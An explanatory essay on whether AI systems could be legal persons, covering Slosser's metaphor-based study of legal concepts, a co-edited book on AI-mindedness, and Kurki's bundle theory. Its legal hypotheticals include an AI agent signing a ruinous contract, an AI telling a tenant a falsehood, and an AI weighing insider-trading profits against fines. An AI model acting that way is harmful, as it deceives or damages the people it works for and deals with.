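# Jacob Livingston Slosser on Legal Personhood and Whether AI Systems Could Be Legal Persons

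## Legal personhood and Slosser's method for studying legal concepts

Jacob Livingston Slosser is an assistant professor of law at the University of Copenhagen who uses cognitive science to examine how legal concepts form and change. His profile at the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre, also lists affiliations with the University of Milan and the AI4People Institute. He took his doctorate at the University of Kent's Brussels School of International Studies and then, according to the University of Kent, held a research fellowship at iCourts, Copenhagen's centre for the study of international courts. He co-edited *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law* (2025), a collection on what kind of mind the law should attribute to AI.

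### What a legal person is

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a person. On the usual account, this means it can hold rights and duties, so it can own things, owe money and go to court. Lawyers call a human being a natural person, and a non-human legal person, such as a company, an artificial person. "Person" is a technical word here, so an entity can be a legal person without being human, being alive or having a mind.

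A six-year-old child is a legal person. She can inherit a house, and she has a claim for compensation if a careless driver injures her. She cannot sell the house herself, and most contracts she signed would not bind her, so a parent or guardian acts for her. A company is also a legal person, although it has no body or feelings. It comes into existence when its founders register it, and it can own a warehouse and owe debts. Directors sign on its behalf, and its creditors ordinarily cannot pursue the shareholders' savings. A forklift in the warehouse is not a legal person. If it crushes a worker's foot, the worker may sue the company, the driver or the manufacturer, but not the forklift.

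The law has so far mostly treated AI systems as things, like a forklift, rather than as persons. That comparison has become awkward because some AI systems can negotiate and agree to terms. A child cannot validly do this and a company does it only through its staff, yet both are legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of an "electronic person" status for advanced robots. The legal theorist Visa Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separable legal positions. Slosser studies an earlier step, how judges come to place a new thing under an old concept.

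Personhood is difficult to study in this way because people can't observe it directly. They can recognize a car by sight, for example, but looking at a company's warehouse doesn't show them that the company is a legal person. Jakubiec (2021), in *Legal Concepts as Mental Representations*, groups personhood with justice and causality as abstract, unlike a cat or a car.

### How a new case acquires an old concept

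In his doctoral thesis, *On the Use of Cognitive Linguistics to Explore Legal Concepts*, Slosser (2018) borrows an example from the legal theorist Dan Hunter. A passenger on an overnight ferry loses his luggage and sues the ferry company. Only two precedents exist. In one, a court held a hotel liable for a guest's stolen luggage, because hospitality includes reasonably safe storage. In the other, a court held that a railway was not liable for luggage lost from a sleeping berth, because the passenger had paid mainly for travel. The court must now decide whether the ferry is more like a hotel or a train.

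This example shows the whole process that Slosser studies. A court faces something that no precedent covers. The judge describes it through a familiar concept, here the hotel or the train, and cites the cases that use that concept. In doing so, the judge brings the assumptions of those cases into the new one. A judge who calls the ferry a hotel also accepts, often without argument, that passengers entrust their belongings to their host. The choice of description may decide the case, yet judges tend to explain it least. Slosser complains that they use phrases such as "must be understood as" to assert a meaning without showing how they reached it.

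His main tool is conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in 1980. A conceptual metaphor is a systematic way of understanding one thing, often abstract, through the structure of another, often concrete. Linguists call the first the target and the second the source. When people say that someone "couldn't defend his argument", argument is the target and war is the source.

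As a legal example, Slosser discusses a study by the legal scholar Linda Berger, who found that the US Supreme Court's campaign finance decisions combine three metaphors: a corporation is a person, spending money is speaking, and the free market is the right model for questions about speech. To anyone who accepts all three, a cap on corporate spending looks like silencing a speaker. Someone who describes the same spending as buying influence will notice other features of it and probably reach a different conclusion. Researchers call this effect of word choice framing.

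Matthew McGlone, a critic of the theory, asked why people who supposedly understand theories as buildings never wonder about a theory's hallways or sprinkler systems. Slosser replies, following the psychologist Raymond Gibbs, that the theory does not require every feature of the source concept to carry over. Corporate personhood supports his reply. Courts let companies own land and bring lawsuits, and no one infers that a company can marry. A court that called an AI system a person would likewise still have to decide which features of persons applied to it.

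Slosser also rejects the idea that a legal concept is a checklist of conditions. Categories have better and worse examples, and people judge doubtful members by their likeness to a typical one, the prototype. He takes from the legal theorist Steven Winter two ways this can go wrong. People may assume that every member resembles the prototype, or they may deny that an untypical member belongs at all, as when someone insists that modern art is not "real" art. The typical person is presumably an adult human, so people might credit a chatbot with human intentions because it converses, or dismiss the question of its legal status because it is not human.

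### The Safe Harbour study

Slosser developed his method by studying privacy law. His central case is *Schrems*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in October 2015. Maximillian Schrems had complained about the transfer of his Facebook data to the United States. The Court struck down the European Commission's 2000 decision that a set of "Safe Harbour" principles adequately protected such data.

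In paragraph 78 of the *Schrems* judgment, the Court held that the Commission had little discretion in judging whether a foreign country protects data adequately, partly because so many people's rights were at risk. In support it cited an earlier data case, which cited a judgment about police DNA records, which in turn cited judgments about the eviction of a Gypsy family and a dispute over frozen embryos. The chain goes back further to cases about the criminal law on homosexual acts in Northern Ireland and a family kept out of its own house in Guernsey. The "margin of appreciation" links these cases. It is the latitude that judges leave to public authorities, and it tends to narrow as the right at stake becomes more intimate. The older cases mostly concern how deeply a state had intruded into a few lives, so it is puzzling how the number of people affected by the transfers in *Schrems* came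 to count in the same way.

To find out, Slosser followed the citations by hand from each cited paragraph to the paragraphs it cited, and so on until there were no more to follow. Paragraph 78 led to a network of 157 passages, and paragraph 91, on safeguards against unlawful access to data, led to one of 96. No other paragraph led to more than 11. Most of the passages came from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a separate court that hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Slosser used network software to rank the passages by how well connected they were, then closely read the most central cases and some from the edges of the network for comparison.

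To identify metaphors, Slosser adapted a procedure that the linguist Gerard Steen and colleagues had developed in Amsterdam. The coder reads the whole text, divides it into small units of wording, and asks whether each unit has a more basic meaning in other contexts, usually a more concrete or bodily one. If the two meanings contrast, and a reader can understand one by comparison with the other, the unit counts as a metaphor. Slosser then used the program Atlas.ti to label each metaphor at two levels, one for the bare spatial or bodily pattern and one for richer content. For example, he gave the phrase "in the light of that requirement" source labels for light and vision, and target labels for law, the data protection directive and adequate protection. The program could then count how often each source and target occurred together. Slosser wanted to avoid picking metaphors before looking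 at the data, as he thought earlier legal scholars had done.

In *Schrems*, he found 83 sources and 41 targets. Up and down were more common than vision, with 86 occurrences against 31. The label for protection occurred 38 times, 36 of them with up and down. This overlap is less striking than it looks because the directive that the Court was applying already contains the phrase "level of protection", and the judges repeated its metaphor whenever they quoted the test. Law and authority were also sometimes above and sometimes below, which Slosser attributes to competing metaphors. He may be right, but neither result strongly supports a theory that can accommodate both.

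Slosser found a more interesting pattern in the chain of precedent behind *Schrems*, where the cases fell into two families. In the DNA and embryo cases, the judges mostly used language of area and vision, such as blanket powers, broad terms, what a right covers and where the law is clear. In the eviction and Guernsey cases, they used language of weight and force, such as pressing needs and weighty reasons. Slosser expected judgments cited by both families to mix the two vocabularies. He found that they did, and that *Schrems* does too. On his reading, this mixing let the judges treat an intrusion spread over a wide area as equal to a deep one. He calls the result a conceptual blend, a term from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner for a new idea built from parts of two others.

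The second network concerned whether the laws that permit surveillance were good enough. Slosser found that judges reasoned about these laws as if they were checking whether a building was sound. In *Leander*, a Swedish case on security vetting, the Strasbourg court listed twelve safeguards, which he reads as the supports of a structure. He connects this with psychological experiments on framing. In one, Paul Thibodeau found that people were more likely to endorse social reform as an answer to crime if they had read about crime as a virus, and more likely still if the text described the reform as a "treatment". Slosser hypothesizes that judges, too, find a solution more convincing when its metaphor fits the metaphor of the problem.

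He returned to these cases in *Components of Legal Concepts* (2019), a paper for the *European Law Journal*. He reports that the Strasbourg court uses metaphors that fit those in the precedents it cites, and that it presents the winning side's arguments in the same terms, while dissenting judges use different ones. He concludes only that metaphor may contribute to how judges reason.

That caution is justified because one person did all the coding for the thesis, and Slosser acknowledges that no second coder could check his choices. Steen's procedure has produced high agreement between coders, but on other texts. Metaphors might also match because judges copy wording from the judgments they cite, which would leave the same pattern whether or not the metaphor influenced the outcome.

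### COLLAGE

An experiment could separate copying from influence, since the researcher can change the wording while keeping the facts the same. Slosser's postdoctoral project, COLLAGE (Code, Law, and Language), took this approach with funding from the Carlsberg Foundation. According to an older University of Copenhagen staff profile, *Jacob Livingston Slosser*, the project was to explore how changing the language used for a new technology can affect both the judgment people reach and the precedent they choose. It was to run linguistic experiments and then test the results more generally against a body of case law. The project focused on algorithmic decision-making and genetic modification.

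The profile describes the design of COLLAGE but gives no results, so it does not show whether wording changes legal outcomes. Personhood was not one of COLLAGE's two subjects, but the design would be easy to apply to it. Researchers could give groups of lawyers the same dispute about an AI system, vary only the description of the system, and record which precedents each group used.

### One contract, three descriptions

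This example, which is not Slosser's, illustrates the method. A bakery chain lets an AI agent order its supplies. The agent exchanges messages with a flour mill and signs a five-year contract at three times the market price. The contract will ruin the bakery. The bakery refuses to pay, and the mill sues.

If the judge describes the agent as a tool, the signature is the bakery's own. The questions are then all about people, such as who set the agent up, what spending limit they gave it, and whether anyone at the mill realised that something had gone wrong. If the software was defective, the bakery may have a claim against the developer. The relevant precedents involve ordering machines and faulty products, and the question of personhood never arises.

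If the judge thinks of the agent as a company, it becomes a separate party that dealt with the mill in its own name. The judge then asks who registered it, who had authority to act for it, whether it has assets, and whether the mill can pursue the people who profit from it. The case may well end with the question of registration, because nobody registered the agent. This is a limit of Slosser's method, since a description can influence which questions a judge asks but cannot replace a formality that a statute requires.

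If the agent is described as a mind, the judge will ask what it knew about flour prices, whether it intended to bind the bakery for five years, and whether the mill deceived it. The judge will look to precedents on mistake, fraud and disloyal employees, which courts developed for human beings. After days of expert evidence about the agent's logs, the judge might find the agent at fault, only to discover that it owns nothing and cannot pay the mill.

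The events of that night are the same in all three versions, but the deciding factor is the spending limit in one, the company register in another, and the agent's logs in the third. The judge who calls the agent a "tool" has also assumed an answer to the question of personhood, although neither side has argued that question.

Judges do not begin from a neutral vocabulary either. In *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"*, Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "intelligence" encourages people to personify these systems and make misplaced assumptions about their agency. Slosser is not one of the five authors, but his thesis builds on the work of two of them, Steven Winter and Stefan Larsson. Novelli and colleagues accept that lawyers cannot do without metaphor and propose better ones. They describe what AI systems produce as a simulation of linguistic competence.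 But "simulation" is contestable too, and a judge who adopted it would have largely rejected the idea that the system has a mind before hearing any evidence.

Matambanadzo's *The Body, Incorporated* examines how American jurists and scholars have used the human body as a reference point for deciding whether corporations are legal persons, even though a corporation has no body. This is good evidence that lawyers think about artificial persons through the human prototype. Matambanadzo also proposes human embodiment as a guide for future decisions about who counts as a person, but that proposal needs a separate argument. Picturing persons as bodies may explain why software seems an odd candidate for personhood, but it does not show that software is a bad candidate.

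### From description to justification

The same gap is the main objection to using Slosser's method on AI personhood. Even if an experiment proved that judges favour personhood when they read "agent" and oppose it when they read "software", it would not show whether AI systems ought to have rights. Lawyers could use the result to predict those judges' decisions, and perhaps to manipulate them.

Slosser comes closest to an answer in his thesis, where he writes that the "is" should come before the "ought". He considers what judges should do secondary to what they actually do, and he thinks the ethical quality of law lies in people's ability to tell how a case may turn out. This is at best half an answer, because settling the factual question first does not settle the moral one. Predictable rules can also be terrible, as with the laws that made human beings property, which were often predictable.

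A better reply draws on *Embodied Cognition and Legal Concepts*, in which Ubertone, Borghi and colleagues (2023) argue that a lawyer who calls an act theft asserts both that the act has certain properties and that those properties should decide the case. If they are right, saying "the agent is a tool" always includes a claim that ownership and control should matter and that understanding should not. Slosser's method can find such a claim in a judgment where nobody has stated it, and the losing side can then demand reasons for it. There is also a modest moral consequence. If two judges decide identical disputes differently only because one read "tool" and the other "mind", anyone who believes in treating like cases alike has grounds to distrust both decisions.

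The reply does not address the choice of properties itself. Counting metaphors cannot decide whether a capacity to suffer should count for more than the convenience of having someone to sue, because that is a moral and political question. Even Jakubiec, who regards the cognitive explanation of legal concepts as the most fundamental, treats it as one of at least three levels and leaves the question of what law really is largely to the others, which include legal history and analytical philosophy.

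## What Slosser's co-edited book says about AI minds and legal persons

Before lawyers can argue about whether an AI system's intentions or suffering should count, they need some idea of whether it has any. *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law*, which Routledge published on 31 October 2025, addresses this question. Slosser edited the book with the legal theorist Henrik Palmer Olsen, the legal researcher Salome Addo Ravn, the philosopher of religion Johan Eddebo and the political scientist Jonas Hultin Rosenberg. The contributors' fields range from tort law to psychoanalysis.

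### AI-mindedness

*Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law* is about what it calls "AI-mindedness", the mental capacities that AI may have or that people may treat it as having. According to the publisher's description, it is unclear what kind of mind AI might be capable of, and therefore unclear which legal analogy should govern how people attribute reasoning, intent, responsibility, liability and agency to it. This implies that lawyers would first form a view of AI's mind and then choose an analogy. Slosser's research on metaphor suggests that judges may choose the analogy first.

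Suppose a landlord in England lets an AI system answer his tenants' emails. The system falsely tells a tenant that her lease has ended, and she moves out. She can sue for deceit only if whoever made the statement knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. If the court treats the system like a printed form, only the landlord's knowledge matters, and he never saw the email. If it treats the system like an employee, it will ask what the system itself knew, and the landlord will ordinarily be liable for the system's deceit. If it treats the system like a dog, it may ask whether the landlord knew the system tended to make things up, as it would ask whether a dog's owner knew the dog tended to bite.

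Nobody in this dispute has proposed making the system a legal person, but the court still needs a view of the system's mind. That is a good reason to consider mind before legal status. Even if Parliament declared the system a person and the tenant could sue it directly, the court would still have to decide whether the system had known that the lease was running.

### Kinds of understanding

In their introduction, "AI Agents in Law's Empire", Slosser, Olsen and Ravn ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can participate meaningfully in making administrative decisions. According to the University of Bergen's *New publication* notice, they distinguish existential from functional understanding. Roughly, a system has functional understanding if its words serve the same function as those of a person who understands, whatever is happening inside it. Existential understanding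 presumably requires being someone to whom the words matter.

The three authors argue that language models can generate text that people perceive as legally meaningful, and that an office can therefore use them in preparing legal decisions. But they say legal judgment also requires what they call situational understanding, and they find that language models do not show it, at least at present.

This argument is about tasks and does not settle legal status. Still, it makes "Does AI have a mind?" look like a poor test for personhood, because a system might understand enough to draft a decision but not enough to make one.

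Thor Grünbaum and Anders Søgaard approach understanding more generally, through the philosophy of language, in their chapter on language models. Søgaard's separate paper *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) distinguishes five positions on that question. Some people attribute a grasp of meaning to the language model itself, others only to a chatbot that developers have trained further on feedback. They also disagree about the kind of meaning. Inferential meaning lies in how words relate to one another, as "serious illness" relates to "treatment" and "recovery", while referential meaning connects words to things in the world, such as actual illnesses.

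A lawyer who told a court that an AI system had understood a contract would have to say which kind of meaning she had in mind and whether she was talking about the model or the chatbot. Whether she meant the model or the chatbot matters if different companies built them.

Oliver Li's chapter connects the debate on human free will with autonomous artificial systems and artificial suffering. Free will and suffering matter to the law for different reasons. People usually blame someone only if she had some control over what she did, but the law protects newborn babies even though they control nothing. An AI system that could suffer but not choose would therefore have a claim to protection and be a poor target for punishment. If a system could choose but not suffer, blaming it might be fair, though it is hard to see what punishing it would mean.

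### Computer-aided decisions in public offices

Slosser began working on AI in government several years before the book. In *What's in the Box?* (2021), he, Olsen and the computer scientist Thomas Hildebrandt ask what the law requires when a public authority explains a decision made with the help of a computer.

Their example is a Danish parent who cares for a sick child at home and asks the municipality to compensate her for lost earnings. The statute covers "serious, chronic or long-term illness", and the municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious. It must tell her which rule it applied, which facts mattered and how the two connect. It need not describe the caseworker's neurons or education, and the authors conclude that it need not describe the mathematics of an algorithm either, because the parent's protection lies in being able to challenge the decision against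 its legal basis. They looked at the law of Denmark, Germany, France and the UK, along with EU and European human rights law, and found no general requirement of the full transparency that many people demand of AI, so they would hold machines to the standard that already applies to people.

In one of the two arrangements they propose, an office divides its cases at random between an algorithm and human staff, and each drafts decisions for its share. A senior civil servant finalizes and signs all the decisions, which the office then uses to update the algorithm. The human drafts are needed because an algorithm that learned only from its own output could not keep up when, for example, doctors began to diagnose an illness differently. The ability to adapt to such changes is close to what the introduction later calls situational understanding. The 2021 chapter attributes this limit to algorithms'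 dependence on explicit texts. That description fits a system trained on old case files better than a current language model, which an official can also supply with new medical guidance.

The other arrangement is an "administrative Turing test". A caseworker and the algorithm each draft a decision on the same case, and the senior civil servant works from the more convincing draft without knowing who or what wrote it. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt adapt the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to find out whether a machine can think, but they ask only whether the machine's explanations are good enough for the law.

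AI is an aid in both arrangements. An official signs the decision, and the agency stays fully responsible for it, however it was made. The proposal covers only fields with many similar cases and written files, such as land use, consumer complaints and some benefits.

The three come closest to discussing AI's own status in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, an April 2022 essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. They mention a proposal that scientists should study intelligent machines as a class of actors, and comment that machines are perhaps not yet close enough to human intelligence for people to have to see them as "full actors". The remark is tentative and concerns how to study and design decision-making. It doesn't mention rights or duties, so it is not a promise of personhood for machines that match human intelligence. The essay also predates the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide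 to their views on current systems.

Slosser returned to the topic of explanation in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025), which replies to critics such as Sarid and Ben-Zvi. These critics hold that administrative law requires motivating reasons, meaning the reasons the decision-maker actually considered. A person can usually state those reasons when asked, but the critics argue that an opaque AI system has no motivations and so cannot give the explanation the law requires.

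Slosser and Olsen argue that the law requires reasons that justify the decision, and that a system without motivations can supply them. Any motivation that counts is the institution's, so an official who explains a refusal has to reconstruct the authority's reasons, whatever she privately felt about the applicant. Slosser and Olsen also suggest that opaque machines may be preferable to people, who are opaque too and tend to rationalise their behaviour afterwards.

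Slosser and Olsen are right that private motives are not the point of an official letter, but their argument has a weakness. Suppose a caseworker refuses the Danish parent because he dislikes her, then writes a faultless legal explanation. If only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, his letter is fine. Yet *What's in the Box?* includes the Danish rule that an explanation must be truthful. They could reply that the rule concerns the grounds that support a decision, whatever caused it, and that an appeal will catch a refusal without such grounds. That reply works when the law allows only one answer. But when officials have discretion, the law may support both a grant and a refusal, and then the caseworker's dislike has decided the case.

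If an algorithm had learned to disfavour applicants from certain districts, good reasons could hide this bias in the same way. The best answer is the 2021 chapter's recommendation to use algorithms to search large numbers of past decisions for hidden bias. Such a search could expose a pattern that no single letter reveals.

Slosser doesn't say in any of these three works whether an AI system should be a legal person. He and Olsen do argue that a machine can give legally adequate reasons without having motivations, because the reasons belong to an institution. This means a machine can do legally significant work without the law treating it as a person.

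### Arguments for AI personhood

Routledge lists Slosser only as a co-author of the book's introduction. The two general chapters on legal personhood are "Two Routes to Legal Personhood for AI Entities", by the constitutional lawyer Lars Karlander, and "Legal Personhood for AI Systems?", by Olsen and Léonard Van Rompaey. In another chapter, V. Schollaert and J. De Bruyne consider legal personality from the perspective of Belgian liability law.

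Editing these chapters does not commit Slosser to their conclusions, and the editors do not all share the same starting assumptions. Eddebo calls artificial creative agency a "myth" in the title of his chapter. Eddebo, Karlander and Li had also belonged to *Artificial Intelligence, Democracy and Human Dignity*, a Mälardalen University research project on whether strong AI, roughly a machine with a mind like ours, is possible.

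In the wider debate, people usually defend AI personhood on one of two grounds, which may not be the same as Karlander's two routes. Some argue that an AI system could have a mind, or another quality that gives it moral standing, and that the law should recognize this. Others argue that personhood would be useful because it would give people a party to contract with and sue.

Alexander (2025) and two co-authors draw a related distinction and compare three options by how well each would keep the law coherent in the long run. Legislators could keep treating every AI system as an object. They could create "fictional" persons for advanced systems, as they do for companies, with rights and duties that the law could limit. Or they could recognize the systems themselves as "non-fictional" persons, a category that now contains individual human beings. The last option is difficult to defend without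 a view about AI minds, which the company-like option does not seem to require.

### Companies have no minds either

*Beyond Personhood* traces artificial persons from Roman law to companies, trusts and parts of the natural environment, and finds that lawmakers often created them to meet practical governance needs, without assuming they were moral agents. The main objection to starting with AI-mindedness is that if a shipping company can be a legal person, it is not obvious why anyone should have to examine a chatbot's mind before deciding whether it can be one.

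The comparison already has political uses. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, recounts in *Should AIs be people too* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined an idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects some form of AI personhood to arrive in the United States, and points out that lawyers reason by analogy and could build a case for it on the rights of business corporations.

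The objection is correct that an entity does not need a mind to be granted legal personhood. But courts have still attributed minds to companies. In a 1956 English case, Lord Denning likened a company to a human body, with directors as its brain and ordinary staff as its hands. The House of Lords used similar reasoning in 1971, when it decided whether the supermarket chain Tesco was guilty of advertising washing powder at a price that one of its shops did not honour. Tesco's legal personhood was not in doubt, but the judges had to decide which people counted as its mind. They held that the shop's manager, who had failed to check the shelves, was not part of the company's directing mind, so his failure was not the company's and Tesco escaped conviction.

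An AI system set up as a company with no human directors would make this much harder. A judge looking for its brain could choose the person who registered it, the developer or the system itself, but would need some idea of what a mind is to do so. The landlord's email system would raise the same problem if he had incorporated it, because the tenant would still have to prove that someone knew the statement was false.

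Legislators could avoid this problem by making the company liable for false statements regardless of what anyone knew, much as they have made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Under such a rule, it hardly matters whether a judge thinks of the system as a form, an employee or a dog. The case for studying AI-mindedness is therefore strongest in areas of law that depend on knowledge or intention, including fraud and most serious crimes.

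## Kurki's theory of legal personhood applied to AI

Anyone who proposes to make an AI system a legal person should be able to explain what the system would gain, whatever kind of mind it has. Visa Kurki, of the University of Helsinki, has developed one of the most detailed recent accounts of what legal personhood gives its holder. He takes no side on whether AI systems should be legal persons. He argues that most lawyers define a legal person badly, and that their definition makes several different questions about AI look like one.

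### The orthodox view and its difficulty

The usual account of legal personhood, which Kurki (2023) calls the "orthodox view" in *Legal Personhood*, is that legal persons hold or can hold rights or duties. Some lawyers require both rights and duties. In 2014 a New York court refused to give a chimpanzee the rights of a person because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. As Kurki points out, babies cannot bear duties either, so they would not be legal persons under this stricter version.

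If any right is enough, one needs to know what a right is, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. According to the will theory, Ali has a right because he controls Maria's duty and can insist on payment or cancel the debt. According to the interest theory, he has a right because her duty serves his interests.

Kurki tests the orthodox view on enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War, whom lawyers usually class as property and not as legal persons. The law gave them some protection from ill-treatment, so they held rights on the interest theory. They could also appeal against criminal convictions, which gave them a right on the will theory. Courts could punish them for crimes, so they had duties too. On the orthodox view, they were therefore legal persons. Animals raise the same difficulty for the interest theory, because laws against cruelty protect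 their interests, yet lawyers do not regard them as legal persons.

A defender of the orthodox view could accept this result and say that enslaved people were legal persons with very few rights. But then we could know that someone is a legal person and still know almost nothing about how the law treats them.

Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, accepts Kurki's argument but considers it weak because it depends on marginal cases, such as American slavery and trusts for pets. He adds one from Sweden, where companies can hold some rights before registration, although the companies statute rules this out. These cases matter more than Hermansson allows, because an AI system would also be a marginal case, and a definition that works only for ordinary people and registered companies would do little to settle whether it is a legal person.

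### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki's "bundle theory" models personhood on ownership. Owners can normally use, lend, sell or destroy what they own, but someone who is forbidden to demolish his historic house still owns it. Kurki similarly regards personhood as a cluster of legal positions, which he calls incidents. Typical legal persons have nearly all of them, but no single incident is necessary or sufficient. Passive incidents protect and benefit an entity even if it cannot act. Active incidents are for those who can manage their own affairs and answer for what they do. Kurki illustrates the difference by comparing an infant with an adult. The same list of incidents also fits a company, with some adjustments.

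| Incident | Infant | Adult of sound mind | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | | | |
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Yes | No life or body to protect, though US law gives companies some constitutional rights |
| Benefiting from special rights, such as those under a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity from ownership by others | Yes | Yes | Disputed, since shareholders own its shares |
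| Standing in court | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Yes |
| Victim status in criminal law | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example after a theft |
| Suffering harm that the law recognizes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly financial |
| **Active** | | | |
| Making contracts and other legal decisions | No, a guardian decides | Yes | Yes, through its directors |
| Responsibility for wrongs and crimes | No | Yes | Yes, though not for crimes in every country |

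An infant and an adult differ only in the active incidents of legal personhood. A company resembles an adult in its business dealings, but it cannot be killed because it is not alive.

Other people have also had some of the incidents without the rest. Enslaved Americans had criminal responsibility but very few of the benefits. In medieval England an outlaw lost his rights, yet nobody could own him, so he was neither a person nor a thing. A married woman's legal status was for many purposes part of her husband's, and women gained full personhood gradually. These situations don't fit a definition that allows only "person" or "not a person", but Kurki can say that someone was a legal person to a limited extent or for a particular purpose.

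### Three questions about an AI system

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his book *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2019) distinguishes three contexts in which people discuss AI personhood. The first concerns whether an AI has ultimate value, meaning that it matters for its own sake. The second concerns whether it can be responsible for wrongdoing, and the third concerns whether it can take part in commerce.

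Kurki is thinking of future systems that can act much as people do, and he considers it irrelevant for most purposes whether they really think. A contract with an AI makes sense if the other party can rely on the AI to adjust its conduct to what it has signed. This view is close to the functional understanding that Slosser and his co-authors distinguish from existential understanding.

Kurki illustrates ultimate value with imaginary household robots that people believe can feel pain. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act that prohibits gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots do matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights on the interest theory, but Kurki does not think it makes them legal persons, just as similar laws do not make animals legal persons. The robots would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them anymore and the law treated an attempt to shut one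 down as attempted homicide.

Only an AI of ultimate value, meaning one that matters for its own sake, could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or someone in a coma. A purely passive person performs no legal acts, so its personhood consists entirely of the duties that others owe it. Kurki holds that people can normally owe duties only to a being of ultimate value. A museum guard has duties concerning a painting, for example, but he owes them to the museum. An AI without ultimate value could therefore be a legal person only if it could bear duties or exercise legal powers.

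For the same reason, Kurki denies that rivers and religious idols are legal persons, even where a legislature or court has declared that they are. Banaś (2021), in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?*, criticizes this restriction. The restriction also fits awkwardly with Kurki's method, since he uses lawyers' beliefs about slaves and animals against the orthodox view but sets aside Indian lawyers' beliefs about idols. He could reply that he is describing a concept of Western law, but New Zealand's legal system is Western, and in 2017 its parliament gave legal personhood to an entity that comprises the Whanganui River.

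When discussing responsibility, Kurki mainly asks whether punishing an AI would make sense, not whether anyone should do it. Suppose an AI weighs the profits of insider trading against the likely fine. A larger fine could change its conduct even if it felt no guilt. The threat of being disabled could also deter it, even if it did not fear death, because a disabled system cannot reach its goals.

Kurki argues that it would not be enough to require developers to build AI systems that always obey the law, because some developers would refuse and an AI could misunderstand the law. Breaking a contract can also leave everyone better off, as when a hotel moves a family across the road at a discount to make room for a large party. But his case for punishment depends on deterrence, so it does not apply to a system whose behaviour stays the same whatever the penalty.

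### A trading agent with its own money

Most of Kurki's chapter is about commerce. Besides the usual choice between treating an AI as a tool, a representative or a person, he considers how separate the AI's assets and debts are from its owner's, and whether anyone can supervise or cancel the AI's decisions.

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent $10 million to trade wheat. The agent has no feelings, and nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it. If it trades in the bank's name, it is a tool, because the bank owns the money and every contract binds the bank.

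The bank then moves the $10 million into a subsidiary and lets the agent run it, so the bank can now lose only that sum. Kurki compares such arrangements to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to manage. The slave could do business with it, and creditors could claim no more from the master than the fund was worth, but the master could take it back at any time. On the orthodox view, the agent would already be a legal person, because it can decide whether to sue over a debt and has duties distinct from the bank's. Kurki disagrees. He regards the subsidiary as an extension of the bank's personhood as long as the bank can close it.

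The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for the bank to give up all control of the company. It would sign an agreement giving the agent control of the company's decisions and then withdraw as the company's only member. A US model statute allows a company to exist without members for ninety days, but Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit. Kurki does not vouch for Bayern's reading of company law, but he thinks that if it is correct, the agent becomes a legal person.

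The agent can now own wheat, sign contracts and sue a buyer, and a seller can sue it. If it trades illegally, a court can impose a fine, paid from the $10 million. But deleting it is not homicide. Elsewhere Kurki finds it strange to call a woman a "legal person" if she can own property and make contracts but anyone may freely kill her. The agent is in a similar position. The best explanation for treating them differently is that the woman, unlike the agent, has a life that the law ought to protect.

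A harder case is a mill that buys wheat and owes $50,000 for it. The bank has withdrawn and there are no shareholders, so it is unclear who holds the claim-right, the right that corresponds to the mill's duty to pay. Kurki answers that an AI without ultimate value can hold claim-rights as the administrator of a project that humans set up. He imagines a foundation for preserving an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but while they are in office they have an interest in doing their work without interference. An AI that ran the foundation would have the same interest. If the foundation replaced it with a newer AI after five years, the old one would lose its claim-rights.

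This answer has a weakness. If the mill still owes the debt after the software is replaced, the creditor seems to be the company, and the agent seems to be only its director. Kurki writes about a similar example that the claim belongs to the company. Calling the agent a legal person may therefore mean only that it runs one. The mill has to pay either way, but the difference matters to anyone who thinks the agent has gained rights for its own sake.

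Suppose a programming error then makes the agent buy wheat and leave it to rot. This benefits nobody, and the agent is no longer carrying out a human project. Kurki would still class it as a legal person as long as courts recognized its contracts, because he finds the idea of a contractual duty owed to nobody incomprehensible. But he thinks a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake.

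The trading agent could qualify only as what Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) call a fictional person, like a company. They contrast this status with legal identity, by which a state recognizes an individual in its own right and which carries rights the state may not take away, such as freedom from slavery. They expect hybrids of the two statuses to fail. Kurki's theory leaves more room for such hybrids, because legislators could grant some incidents and withhold others. A robot that could suffer might have a claim to legal identity.

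### Fasel's and Hermansson's criticisms

Fasel's *Shaving Ockham* (2021) argues that Kurki misreads two leading animal-rights theorists, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, as supporters of the orthodox view. Both accept that welfare laws can already give animals thin rights. They want animals to have much stronger rights, comparable to human rights, and Fasel argues that they link personhood to these stronger rights. Kurki's reading has some basis, because Wise suggested that legal relations in the strict sense exist only between persons. But Fasel's reading is better on this point, because Wise also wrote that cruelty statutes had already created claim-rights for animals in some places.

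The dispute suggests a simpler definition, on which a legal person is whoever holds fundamental rights. Fasel argues that this definition gives the expected answers for infants, animals and enslaved people, and for companies, since they have a right to property. Kurki has since acknowledged that his theory is harder to explain than the orthodox view and draws less clear boundaries.

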